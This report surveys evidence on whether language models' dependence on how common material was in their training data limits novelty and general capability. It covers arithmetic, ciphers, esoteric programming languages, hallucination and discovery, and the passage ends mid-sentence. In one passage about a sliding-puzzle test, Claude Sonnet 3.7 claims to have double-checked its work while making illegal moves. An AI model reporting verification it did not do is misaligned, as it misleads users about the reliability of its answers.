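# What Persistent Training-Frequency Effects Would Imply for AI Novelty and Forecasts of General Capability

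## The argument from training frequency to limits on novelty

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do better on words, facts and tasks that were common in their training data than on rare ones. This difference is called the frequency effect. Some researchers infer from it, or from closely related failures, that the models will fail on problems nobody has written about. If they are right, general capability (the ability to do most human intellectual work) is further off than many forecasters expect, and AI systems may behave badly in unprecedented situations. Other researchers think the effect is fading, or that developers already have ways around it.

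### Why a text predictor favours common material

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* recounts an interview in which LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts that this method leads to human-level intelligence, estimates that a typical training text has about 30 trillion tokens, which would take some 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day.

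Pretraining lowers the average of −log p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Each occurrence counts once in that average, so common material weighs more. If one expression supplies one token in every thousand and another supplies one in every billion, the same improvement per token lowers the average a million times more for the common expression. Since a model has a limited number of parameters, it tends to learn common material earlier and more exactly. Varied wording also helps, because training has many chances to separate a fact from its phrasing when the fact appears in ten thousand differently worded sentences, and almost none when it appears in two.

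The need to save space pushes models in the other direction, toward learning rules. Jeremy Howard, who in 2018 co-developed one of the first models pretrained on general text and then adapted to a particular task, gives an example in solve.it's *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, a transcript of a March 2026 podcast. To continue a sentence about something "vetoed by the 1956 US president", a model needs to represent who the president was and that presidents, leaders and groups of people exist. Howard's hypothesis was that good prediction forces a model to build such abstractions. Where a task has a rule, a model that has learned it can apply it to rare cases as well as common ones, so a model that has learned the rule for multiplication should multiply 23 as reliably as 24.

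### The arithmetic experiment of 2022

That is nearly the test that Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran. They needed models with a public training text, so that they could count what was in it, and chose three from the research group EleutherAI, with between 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. All three had learned from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents. The researchers counted how often each number appeared in the Pile and asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", usually with a few worked examples in front. They then sorted the numbers by frequency and computed a performance gap:

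Δ = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the least common 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model did more than 20 percentage points better on multiplications that began with 24 than on those that began with 23. Its results with sixteen worked examples were these:

| Task | Average accuracy (%) | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9 | 73.3 |
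| Addition | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Years to months | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The gap disappeared in the last row, where the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. Razeghi and colleagues think the model probably generalised because the task was so simple, though they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing.

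The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers must be zero when a model gets everything wrong or everything right, so it can only be large in between. When models converted minutes to seconds, going from two worked examples to sixteen raised accuracy from 25.5% to 58.4%, but it also widened the gap from 62.5 to 82.7 points because accuracy rose more on common numbers than on rare ones. Better prompting therefore did not remove the frequency effect in these models. Testing models of this size could not show what happens to the effect as accuracy approaches 100%.

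The researchers also make no causal claim. Round numbers, for example, are both common in text and easy to multiply, which could confound the result. The researchers note that even the "rare" numbers in their study appeared in the Pile millions of times, so the experiment compared very common numbers with extremely common ones. It tested nothing that was new to the models in the way that an unsolved scientific problem is new. The models were also small and had none of the reasoning training that later became standard, so the finding does not show how large the effect is now.

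### Rare items, new combinations and new concepts

People who discuss this subject use the word "new" for different things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

A *rare item* is something that appears only a few times in the training data, such as the opening hours of a village bakery listed on two web pages.

A *new combination* is a problem that is absent from the training data although all its parts are present. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus borrows an example from the linguist Steven Pinker: "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". The verb was a new combination when Pinker made it up, but English speakers understand it at once because they know the name, the prefix and the ending.

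A *new concept* is an idea that is neither present nor named in the training data. Zero would be a new concept for a model trained only on text written before anyone calculated with zero.

Frequency means something different in each case. A rare item has a small positive count, so an experiment like the one on arithmetic, done with much lower counts, would directly measure how well a model handles it. For a new concept, there is nothing to count. A new combination has a count of zero as a whole, but its parts may have counts in the millions, so the expected performance depends on which count matters. Razeghi and colleagues counted in several ways. For multiplication with two worked examples, the gap was 77.6 points when they sorted by the first number alone, 79.3 when they sorted by how often the two numbers appeared near each other, and 89.9 when they sorted by how often the first number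 appeared near the correct answer. Familiarity with the parts therefore accounted for most of the effect, and familiarity with something closer to the whole problem added to it.

### The argument in five steps

With those distinctions in hand, the sceptical argument looks like this:

1. Performance falls with frequency. A model does worse on what was rare in its training data than on what was common.
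2. The effect is persistent. It remains after more scale (larger models and more training data), better prompting, and reasoning training, which teaches a model, mostly by rewarding good outputs, to write out intermediate steps before it answers.
3. New problems are the extreme case of low frequency.
4. So models do badly on new problems.
5. General capability, and safe conduct in circumstances without precedent, require doing well on new problems.

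It follows that models of the present type will not reach general capability, and that nobody should trust them in unprecedented situations.

Researchers can test steps 1 and 2 by measurement. Step 3 is an extrapolation, and the argument depends mostly on it. Someone who has measured accuracy on items that occur a million, a thousand and ten times in the training data still has to guess what happens at zero. The guess is least risky for a fact with no underlying rule, since a model cannot work out the hours of a bakery that its training data never mentions. It is much riskier for a new combination, where a rule may carry over. For a new concept, the frequency curve does not indicate whether a model would succeed or fail.

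Step 4 also does not follow from the earlier steps alone. The frequency effect is a difference between performance on common and rare problems, and it can persist while performance on both improves. A model that gets 99% of common problems right and 95% of rare ones shows a frequency effect but still does well on rare problems. To reach step 4, a sceptic needs evidence of how poorly models perform on rare problems, as well as evidence that they perform worse on them than on common ones.

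### Who argues this way

Few sceptics state all five steps. Most of them start from failures on unfamiliar problems and treat frequency as part of the explanation.

François Chollet and Matthew Watson come closest to the full version of the argument in their deep learning textbook, extracts of which appear in Mynavi News' *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (2026). They write that whether a language model can solve a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is and not at all on how complex it is. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was asked which is heavier, ten kilograms of steel or one kilogram of feathers. For some months after its release it answered that they weigh the same, because the trick question with one kilogram of each was so common online. Another example asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1. According to Chollet and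 Watson, models usually get it right with values that often appear online, such as three and two, and easily go wrong with others. They also assert step 2, writing that scale raises scores on benchmarks that are close to memory tests but doesn't change the basic limitation.

These are good examples of a model failing on an easy new combination that resembles a very common item. They are weaker evidence for step 2, because the steel and feathers error dates from a few months after ChatGPT's release.

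Marcus has made this case for the longest. He argues that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data, but that their generalisations tend to break down outside it. He calls this the training distribution argument, while others speak of distribution shift. In 1998 he trained small networks to reproduce their input, using only even numbers written in binary. As he told Communications of the ACM, the networks handled some even numbers they had not seen before but failed on odd numbers. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so no training example had a 1 in the last place. By the definitions above, an odd number was arguably a new combination of digits the networks had often seen. This is cleaner evidence than most of what followed, because Marcus controlled the training data and knew exactly what was missing. It is unclear how well results from tiny networks in 1998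 apply to a model with billions of parameters trained on trillions of tokens.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus extended the argument to reasoning models. He relied on experiments by researchers at Apple with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Supplying the solution procedure did not help. Marcus concluded that the chance of such models reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed "truly remote".

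He admits that many people also fail with eight discs, which weakens his argument. He answers that machines ought to combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. That may be a sensible thing to want, but it raises the standard from matching people to outperforming them. He comes close to stating a second difficulty himself when he complains that programs for solving the puzzle are freely available on the web. The Tower of Hanoi is among the most familiar puzzles in computer science, so if models fail on it, rarity is not the obvious explanation. The length of the solution, 255 moves for eight discs, looks like a better one.

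Marcus also explicitly makes the safety claim in step 5. In Communications of the ACM, he writes of driverless cars that "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new." Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he went further at a conference in December 2025, telling an interviewer that "you can't really align them", meaning that developers cannot reliably make language models act as intended.

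In a 2026 interview, reported in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus limited the claim to *pure* language models and said that large AI companies have quietly begun to add symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs. That qualification matters for how he reads the latest results. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical findings in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, allowed that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might only exploit a field in which software can verify the answers. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced an apparent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" and attributed it to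 months of human guidance, which he said current AI could not have done without.

Howard's version of the argument is the most careful about kinds of novelty. In this report's terms, he accepts that language models can produce new combinations but denies that they can produce new concepts. He says flatly that they cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution, and compares them to a curve fitted to points on a page, which shoots off in wild directions beyond those points. But he thinks the space between the points is enormous, and that combining remembered things in interesting ways is a form of creativity that models are "actually quite good at".

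His main example is a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Anthropic had Claude write in the language Rust. Anthropic presented it as independent work because Claude had no access to the source code of existing compilers while writing it. In extracts collected in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard replies that the training data already contained such code many times over, and that the job was "an interpolation between parts of the training data". Chris Lattner, who created the widely used Clang compiler, had told him that Claude's version reproduced a design decision that Lattner regards as his own mistake and that nobody else had made, which is hard to attribute to chance. Howard says the same of recent solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though there he is relaying what mathematicians have told him.

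One problem with this position is that "outside the distribution" can become a label for any failure. A reader commenting beneath the extracts argues that if the training distribution includes everything anyone has written and every abstract recombination of it, it is hard to say what lies outside, and blaming a failure on straying outside it "explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance". Howard reports that models collapse several times a day when his own research takes them somewhere new. He may well be right about the cause, but he has not counted anything, and the same reader attributes such failures mostly to missing context, having found that models do far better once someone has told them everything relevant about the problem.

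In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues from models' failures on easy tasks. Sotala gave several models a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a board of nine squares and asked for the shortest solution. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made illegal moves and lost track of pieces while claiming to have double-checked its work. GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, but a solver program found a solution in 15. Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm, and when given the actual puzzle it wrote code that found the 15-move solution.

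He argues that, given everything else the models can do, one would expect them to succeed at these simple tasks. He infers from their failure that their abilities do not generalise well, and concludes that a system that cannot generalise to a child's puzzle will not handle the novelty that AGI must handle. He adds that later success on these particular tasks would be "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI, since developers could train models on them.

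The last point is fair about training on the test. But if failures count for the thesis and successes on the same tasks do not count against it, some other evidence must be able to count against it. Sotala says he would change his mind if scaling went back to improving generalisation at its former rate. He also revised his view of reasoning models. He was at first about 70% confident that they would not change his conclusion, but he cut that to 30% at most after discussion with readers, one of whom had reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved the sliding puzzle by writing its own search program.

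Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, accepts much of this diagnosis but is far less pessimistic. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he writes that language models are far more general than earlier AI but far less general than people, who learn a wider range of tasks from vastly less text. Developers have now used nearly all the open text on the web, so improving a model in a niche of healthcare or finance means finding or generating data for that niche. Teaching it to use a web browser means building simulated environments in which it can practise. Ng rejects the idea that this piecemeal, laborious work leads to AGI in a few years, but he expects it to keep producing rapid progress. On his account, when something is rare in the training data and matters enough, developers pay to make it more common. That works for rare items and for many new combinations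 that someone can foresee, but it is harder to see how anyone could commission training data for a concept that nobody has had.

### Four replies, and the step each one attacks

Those who think the argument fails do not all object to the same part of it.

- The frequency effect fades as models improve, which denies step 2.
- A new combination is not rare in the relevant sense, because the model has met all of its parts many times, which denies step 3.
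- Checking and retrying compensate for unreliable attempts, so that a system can solve a new problem even though most of its single answers are wrong, which blocks the inference to step 4.
- General capability does not need the missing kind of novelty, or a new method will soon supply it, which denies step 5 or else the inference from step 5 to distant dates.

The reply that the effect fades is old. When the dispute was over GPT-2 and GPT-3, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* pointed out that newer versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's published lists. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that things had improved and asked what it means "when the things that we break get better over time", but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both sides were looking at the same record. Astral Codex Ten extrapolated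 from how quickly particular failures disappeared, and Marcus from how easily critics found new ones. Neither had a measure of rarity to show whether the new failures were further from the training data than the old ones.

Another commenter on Howard's remarks supports the reply about new combinations with an account of human invention. The commenter says that people usually solve hard problems by combining three to five ideas, and that several groups often solve one at nearly the same time because the last missing idea has just appeared. If most discovery works this way, a model that knows every published idea and combines them well would do much of it, and a weakness at forming new concepts would matter less often than Howard supposes. The commenter concedes that current models are worse at working out how ideas fit together than at knowing them, and worse still at inventing a missing one.

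Howard's interviewer, Tim Scarfe, raised the reply about checking with him directly, proposing that models become creative once they work under outside constraints such as critics and verifiers. His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes programs and keeps those that score well on automatic tests. Howard answered that going outside the distribution is "something that that type of mathematical model can't do", or at least cannot do well. In these exchanges, people who hope for a new method usually point to continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. The commenter who described invention as assembly thinks its absence explains much of what Howard has noticed, because people move beyond what they know in small steps over months, and a model that cannot retain one step cannot build on it.

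## How strongly reasoning models still depend on frequency

The sceptical argument starts with two claims: that models do worse on rare material, and that this weakness persists as they improve. Measurements support the first claim well but are mixed on the second. Reasoning models have become much less sensitive to how common a task is, but they still make more mistakes when the right answer is an unusual piece of text.

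### Ciphers, acronyms and improbable sentences

A fair test of frequency effects needs pairs of tasks that are equally hard but differ in how common they are. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) built such pairs and gave them to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it, and the "embers" are the traces this training leaves on other tasks.

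One pair of tasks used shift ciphers, which encode a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on web forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. It is more than 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, though anyone who understands the rule can decode both. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Another pair used acronyms, and all five models did much better at joining the first letters of seven words, a common task, than at joining their second letters, a rare one.

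McCoy and colleagues also kept the task the same and varied the answer. Some of their rot-13 messages decoded to ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others decoded to scrambled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. GPT-2, an older language model, estimated the probabilities. They measure how much a sentence resembles ordinary text, and a sentence can score high without appearing in the training data.

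So there are two kinds of dependence, one on task frequency and one on answer probability. The researchers explain both with Bayes' rule. Given a coded message x, a model looks for the output y that maximises

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · P(y)

In a cipher, only one sentence fits the encoded message, so P(x | y) is zero for every other sentence and P(y) should make no difference. But a trained model's estimate of P(x | y) is never exact, so several sentences remain possible and P(y) makes the model favour the most ordinary one. GPT-4, for instance, decoded a sentence about names being "chanted for security reasons" as "changed for security reasons". Task frequency matters because a model that has seen few examples of a cipher estimates P(x | y) less accurately. When that estimate is nearly worthless, the output depends almost entirely on P(y). For example, GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift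 of 10 as Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers, and GPT-4 did better than the smaller GPT-3.5 on almost every task, but neither change removed the effects of task frequency and answer probability. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for language models, not that the models cannot handle them.

### What changed with o1

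In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran some of the same tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

Dependence on task frequency shrank the most. On all five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both. It formed 100% of first-letter acronyms correctly and 99.9% of second-letter ones. Scores this close to 100% leave no room for a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder by having o1 sort lists in which every word began with the letter i and decode ciphers whose answers were improbable sentences. On these harder versions, o1 did better at the common tasks, alphabetical order and rot-13, than at the rare ones, reverse alphabetical order and rot-12.

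On ciphers, o1's accuracy depended on the probability of the answer at least as much as GPT-4's did. o1 got 92% right for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable, a gap of 45 points compared with 38 for GPT-4. It was more accurate than GPT-4 on both groups.

o1 also works through a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers, and users can see how many tokens that took. It used more tokens for improbable answers on all four of the tasks that varied the answer. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost the same. On three of the five task pairs, token use was about equal.

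Reasoning training may have taught o1 to decode letter by letter, a procedure that works as well for a shift of 12 as for a shift of 13. But o1 has to write the decoded sentence as text, and at that step it probably still favours ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that o1 may also favour chains of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. OpenAI has not published enough about o1 to confirm either idea.

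No one appears to have published the same tests on a later reasoning model, so the cleanest series of measurements stops two years ago.

### Three meanings of "persistent"

The o1 results show why it matters what a sceptic means by a persistent frequency effect.

**The accuracy gap stays the same.** Accuracy on common items cannot exceed 100%, so a fixed gap of 45 points would keep accuracy on rare items at or below 55% however much the model improved. This version supports the sceptic most strongly, because if neither scale nor reasoning training narrows the gap between common and rare items, there is little reason to expect them to help with new ones. The cipher results for improbable answers resemble this pattern, though they compare only two models.

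The gap shrinks but doesn't close, and even a small gap can matter on long tasks. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which gets 99% of common items right and 95% of rare ones, faces a task of 50 steps. If every step must be right and no one corrects mistakes, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, with common steps and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with rare ones. A model like this could answer short unfamiliar questions well and still fail at long unfamiliar projects, such as most research. The problem is smaller if something catches errors along the way.

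If reasoning models answer rare items as accurately as common ones but need more tokens to do so, cheaper computing would eventually make up for the difference. How long that would take depends on how quickly the number of tokens rises as items become rarer. Going from a million occurrences in the training data to one takes six tenfold drops. If each drop doubled the number of tokens needed, the rarest item would need 64 times as many as the most common, which is often affordable. If each drop multiplied the tokens by ten, it would need a million times as many. McCoy and colleagues compared only two levels of frequency for each task, so their data are not enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

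Limiting tokens lowers accuracy on problems that need more of them. Measured accuracy gaps therefore depend partly on how much reasoning the experimenters allowed.

### Models with public training data

The best-controlled recent measurements come from smaller models whose training data anyone can inspect. None of them is a reasoning model.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models of 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four different collections of text. For each collection they calculated how well its word frequencies matched those of a benchmark:

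UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

The measure compares Q(w), the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, with P(w), the word's share of the training text. A lower value means a closer match. Nearly every benchmark word appeared in all four collections, so the collections differed mainly in how often each word appeared. A closer match was associated with higher accuracy on all ten benchmarks.

Collections of text differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They took one large web collection, discarded the documents that matched seven benchmarks worst, and trained each model on the same total number of tokens. Accuracy on those seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit by which the match improved, but there was no trend on four other benchmarks. This is strong evidence that what is common in the training text affects scores, and that the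 benefit does not extend far beyond the targeted benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about word frequency itself, because a filter that selects documents with the right words also selects documents on the right subjects. The models also answered by assigning the highest probability to one of several given options, which probably favours familiar wording more than reasoning to an answer does.

Frequency also affects how a model stores facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for relations that a model represents linearly, so that a single linear formula takes its internal representation of Miles Davis to "trumpet" and that of Cat Stevens to "guitar". Such representations formed reliably once the two halves of a fact had appeared together, averaged over the relation, about 4,447 times for a model with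 1 billion parameters and 1,998 times for a related model with 7 billion. The larger model needed fewer than half as many repetitions, which fits the view that scale weakens the frequency effect, at least over this range.

A similar result for numbers bears on the 2022 finding that models multiply common numbers better than rare ones. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues compared nine base models, which have had only pretraining. Where large integers were scarcer in the training text, models tended to represent them closer together internally, and models that did so were worse at identifying the larger of two numbers. The authors call this evidence correlational.

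At least one study, *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word* (Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser, 2026), found no frequency effect. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether a verb is literal or metaphorical, as in "the committee absorbed the cost". They left 30 verbs out of this training. The model scored 0.672 on those verbs and 0.817 on verbs it had trained on, where guessing gives about 0.5. Its scores on the omitted verbs did not correlate with how common the verbs were in pretraining. The model did as well on the omitted verbs when the researchers hid them and left only the surrounding sentence, which suggests that frequency matters less when the context is enough to determine the answer. But none of the 30 verbs is rare in English, and they include "go", "make", "find" and "break", so the study was unlikely to find a large effect.

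### When a familiar answer competes with the prompt

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether current GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web search, let familiar answers override information in the prompt. In one example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, since people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be there.

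The larger of the two tests had 2,925 questions. Each described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many of the errors, the model failed to use facts it gave correctly when asked about them separately. The other test had 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. DeepSeek got 36.4% wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

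Much newer systems still make the same sort of mistake as the old ChatGPT error about steel and feathers. The weakness varies tenfold between developers, which suggests that it is not a fixed property of language models. The researchers wrote the questions as traps, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to training frequency. They support this with a theorem that, roughly, the odds of the tempting answer over the right one are at least the ratio of their training frequencies, adjusted for how confidently each line of thought leads to its answer. To derive it, they assume that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two candidates. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the dispute is about how much the prompt changes those odds. They acknowledge that the assumption covers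 only some cases, and that a model which has seen the two candidates discussed together may use the prompt correctly. The error rates are therefore good evidence that models follow familiar patterns even when explicit information contradicts them, but training frequency is only a plausible explanation for this.

### Rare programming languages

The closest thing to a frequency test of 2026 frontier models uses programming languages that hardly anyone writes. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. It also tested the models on the same problems in five esoteric languages, invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands, and Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Even with the language's full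 documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, and every problem solved was from the easiest quarter.

Adding three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, but examples help more when a rare language resembles a common one. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, found that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% for Pyth, which derives from Python.

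Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported very different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and try again, on four of the languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The table compares GPT-5.4 in the two studies, using its best result from any prompting method in the earlier one, and adds Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the later one.

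| Language | Repositories on GitHub | GPT-5.4 writing the code directly (%) | GPT-5.4 as an agent (%) | Sonnet 4.6 as an agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 15.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 70.0 |

The strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language directly. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, and that version passed every test, though it was 13 times as long. When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 27. Generators in JavaScript and Rust also worked well, so the agents needed some familiar language to work in, but not Python specifically.

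So the frequency effect may still be there, since both models remain poor at writing Brainfuck directly, but it no longer stops them from producing a working program. GPT-5.4 seems to reach equal accuracy with more effort, but weaker models don't. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 5% of the Brainfuck problems, and Sharma and colleagues found that it stayed near that level however many times they let it run its code. A written description of the winning strategy hardly helped the weaker agents. A small library of code for building generators raised the number of Brainfuck problems Sonnet solved from 12 to 64, but raised Haiku's only from 4 to 7. Extra effort helps only if a model can find a workable approach or use one it is given.

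### Rarity or difficulty

The main confound in all this work is that rare things may also be harder. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the five esoteric languages in the table, yet Sonnet does worst on it. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, yet GPT-5.4 solved nothing in it when writing directly. Rarity alone would not produce this order. Sharma and Chopra argue that both scarcity and the languages' deliberately awkward design hold models back, and they consider the design more important. The drop from 100% in Python to 11% or less is therefore an upper limit on the effect of frequency here, and no one knows how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

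Matched pairs of tasks better separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. The clearest example in the original study by McCoy and colleagues is Pig Latin, which moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Versions differ on words that start with a vowel. In the Pile, the researchers found 68 descriptions that add "way" to such words, 46 that add "ay", 26 that add "yay" and 8 that add "hay". They also invented a version that adds "say", which appeared nowhere in the Pile. When models translated English into Pig Latin, their accuracy broadly followed these counts. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because the versions differ by only a letter or so.

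Even carefully chosen pairs of tasks can differ in more than frequency. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter. A model that shifts the wrong way therefore still decodes rot-13 correctly but gets rot-12 wrong, which may explain some of the gap between the two ciphers.

The other difficulty is that companies do not disclose what they train frontier models on. Researchers instead count words in public web text or GitHub repositories, which leaves out whatever a company generates for its own reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had o1 practise on thousands of ciphers with every possible shift, rot-12 would have been common in o1's training however rare it is online, and o1's improvement would show only that the shift was no longer rare. This error makes the frequency effect look smaller than it is, while differences in difficulty make it look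 larger. Merullo and colleagues partly got around this secrecy by estimating how often a term occurred in a model's training data from the way the model represents facts internally. But the method needs access to the model's internals, so only the companies themselves could use it on GPT-5.4 or Claude.

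## Facts seen once in training and the capacity for discovery

The measurements so far concern words, tasks and facts that appear in the training text, if only a few times, whereas a discovery is by definition absent from it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, connect the two with an old statistical idea, that the things a data set contains exactly once give an estimate of how much it leaves out. They trained models on data with more or fewer once-seen items and counted how many new materials and DNA edits the models got right. The models with more once-seen data made more discoveries, which counts against the view that rarity in training data only does harm.

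### Estimating what the data left out

If someone collects 10,000 true statements from one source, such as a database of materials, and 500 of them occur only once, the next statement from that source has about a 5% chance of being new. A statement removed at random from the collection has a 5% chance (500 in 10,000) of appearing nowhere among the other 9,999, because only statements that occur once have no other copy. The next statement is compared with 10,000 statements instead of 9,999, so its chance of being new is almost the same.

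That 5% estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of true statements that the data do not contain. A fact that occurs exactly once is a *monofact*, and the share of monofacts in the data is the monofact rate. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite a guarantee of its accuracy. With N independent samples, the estimate is off by at most

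1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence the margin is about five percentage points, as large as the estimate in the example. For a million samples it is half a point.

The missing mass measures how often new statements would turn up, not how important they are. For ordinary web text, most of it probably comes from material like the opening hours of village bakeries. A theory that nobody was close to writing down would add almost nothing to it.

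### A frontier of plausible statements

The proof starts from the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) that a calibrated model must produce false statements at about the rate of the missing mass. A model is calibrated in this sense if each probability it gives equals the average probability, in the source, of all the statements to which it gives that probability. Such a model produces unseen statements about as often as the source does, provided it gives no unseen statement the same probability as a seen one.

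Kalai and Vempala assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. These assumptions fit birthdays, since nothing in a text reveals the birthday of someone it never mentions. They set aside facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120523, and see no statistical reason for models to get those wrong. But under these assumptions discovery is practically impossible, because anything new that a model produces is almost certainly false.

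Uzunoglu and colleagues think scientific discoveries differ from both birthdays and inequalities because scientists often reach them by guessing, using evidence that makes an idea plausible without settling it. They therefore divide unseen statements into two groups. The *frontier* contains plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. The rest are arbitrary statements, almost all of them false. For example, a formula for an iron compound with balanced electric charges might be on the frontier, but a random string of elements and numbers would not.

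From this they derive an exchange rate between discoveries and false statements. Let γ be the average probability of truth among the frontier statements that a model produces, with each statement weighted by how often the model produces it. Then a share γ of them should be true and a share 1 − γ false, so that

expected discoveries / expected false frontier statements = γ / (1 − γ)

If every frontier statement is true with probability 0.1, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements is 1 to 9. At a probability of 0.5, it is 1 to 1. Since γ lies between α and β, the ratio lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

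The probabilities are conditional on the training data, so no learning method can beat β without further information. A model can improve its ratio only by favouring the likelier candidates, which Uzunoglu and colleagues associate with incremental science.

The model also makes false statements from outside the frontier. Let ρ be the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If ρ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, 5% of the unseen statements are discoveries, and the model makes 19 false statements for every discovery.

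Mathematics fits this scheme badly. A provable but unproved theorem follows from axioms in every model's training data, so its probability given the data is arguably 1. The framework treats statements with a probability near 1 as obvious, yet a proof can take centuries to find. Mathematicians are limited by the work of deriving consequences, which a theory of missing information does not cover.

### The ceiling and the floor

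The ceiling on discovery is

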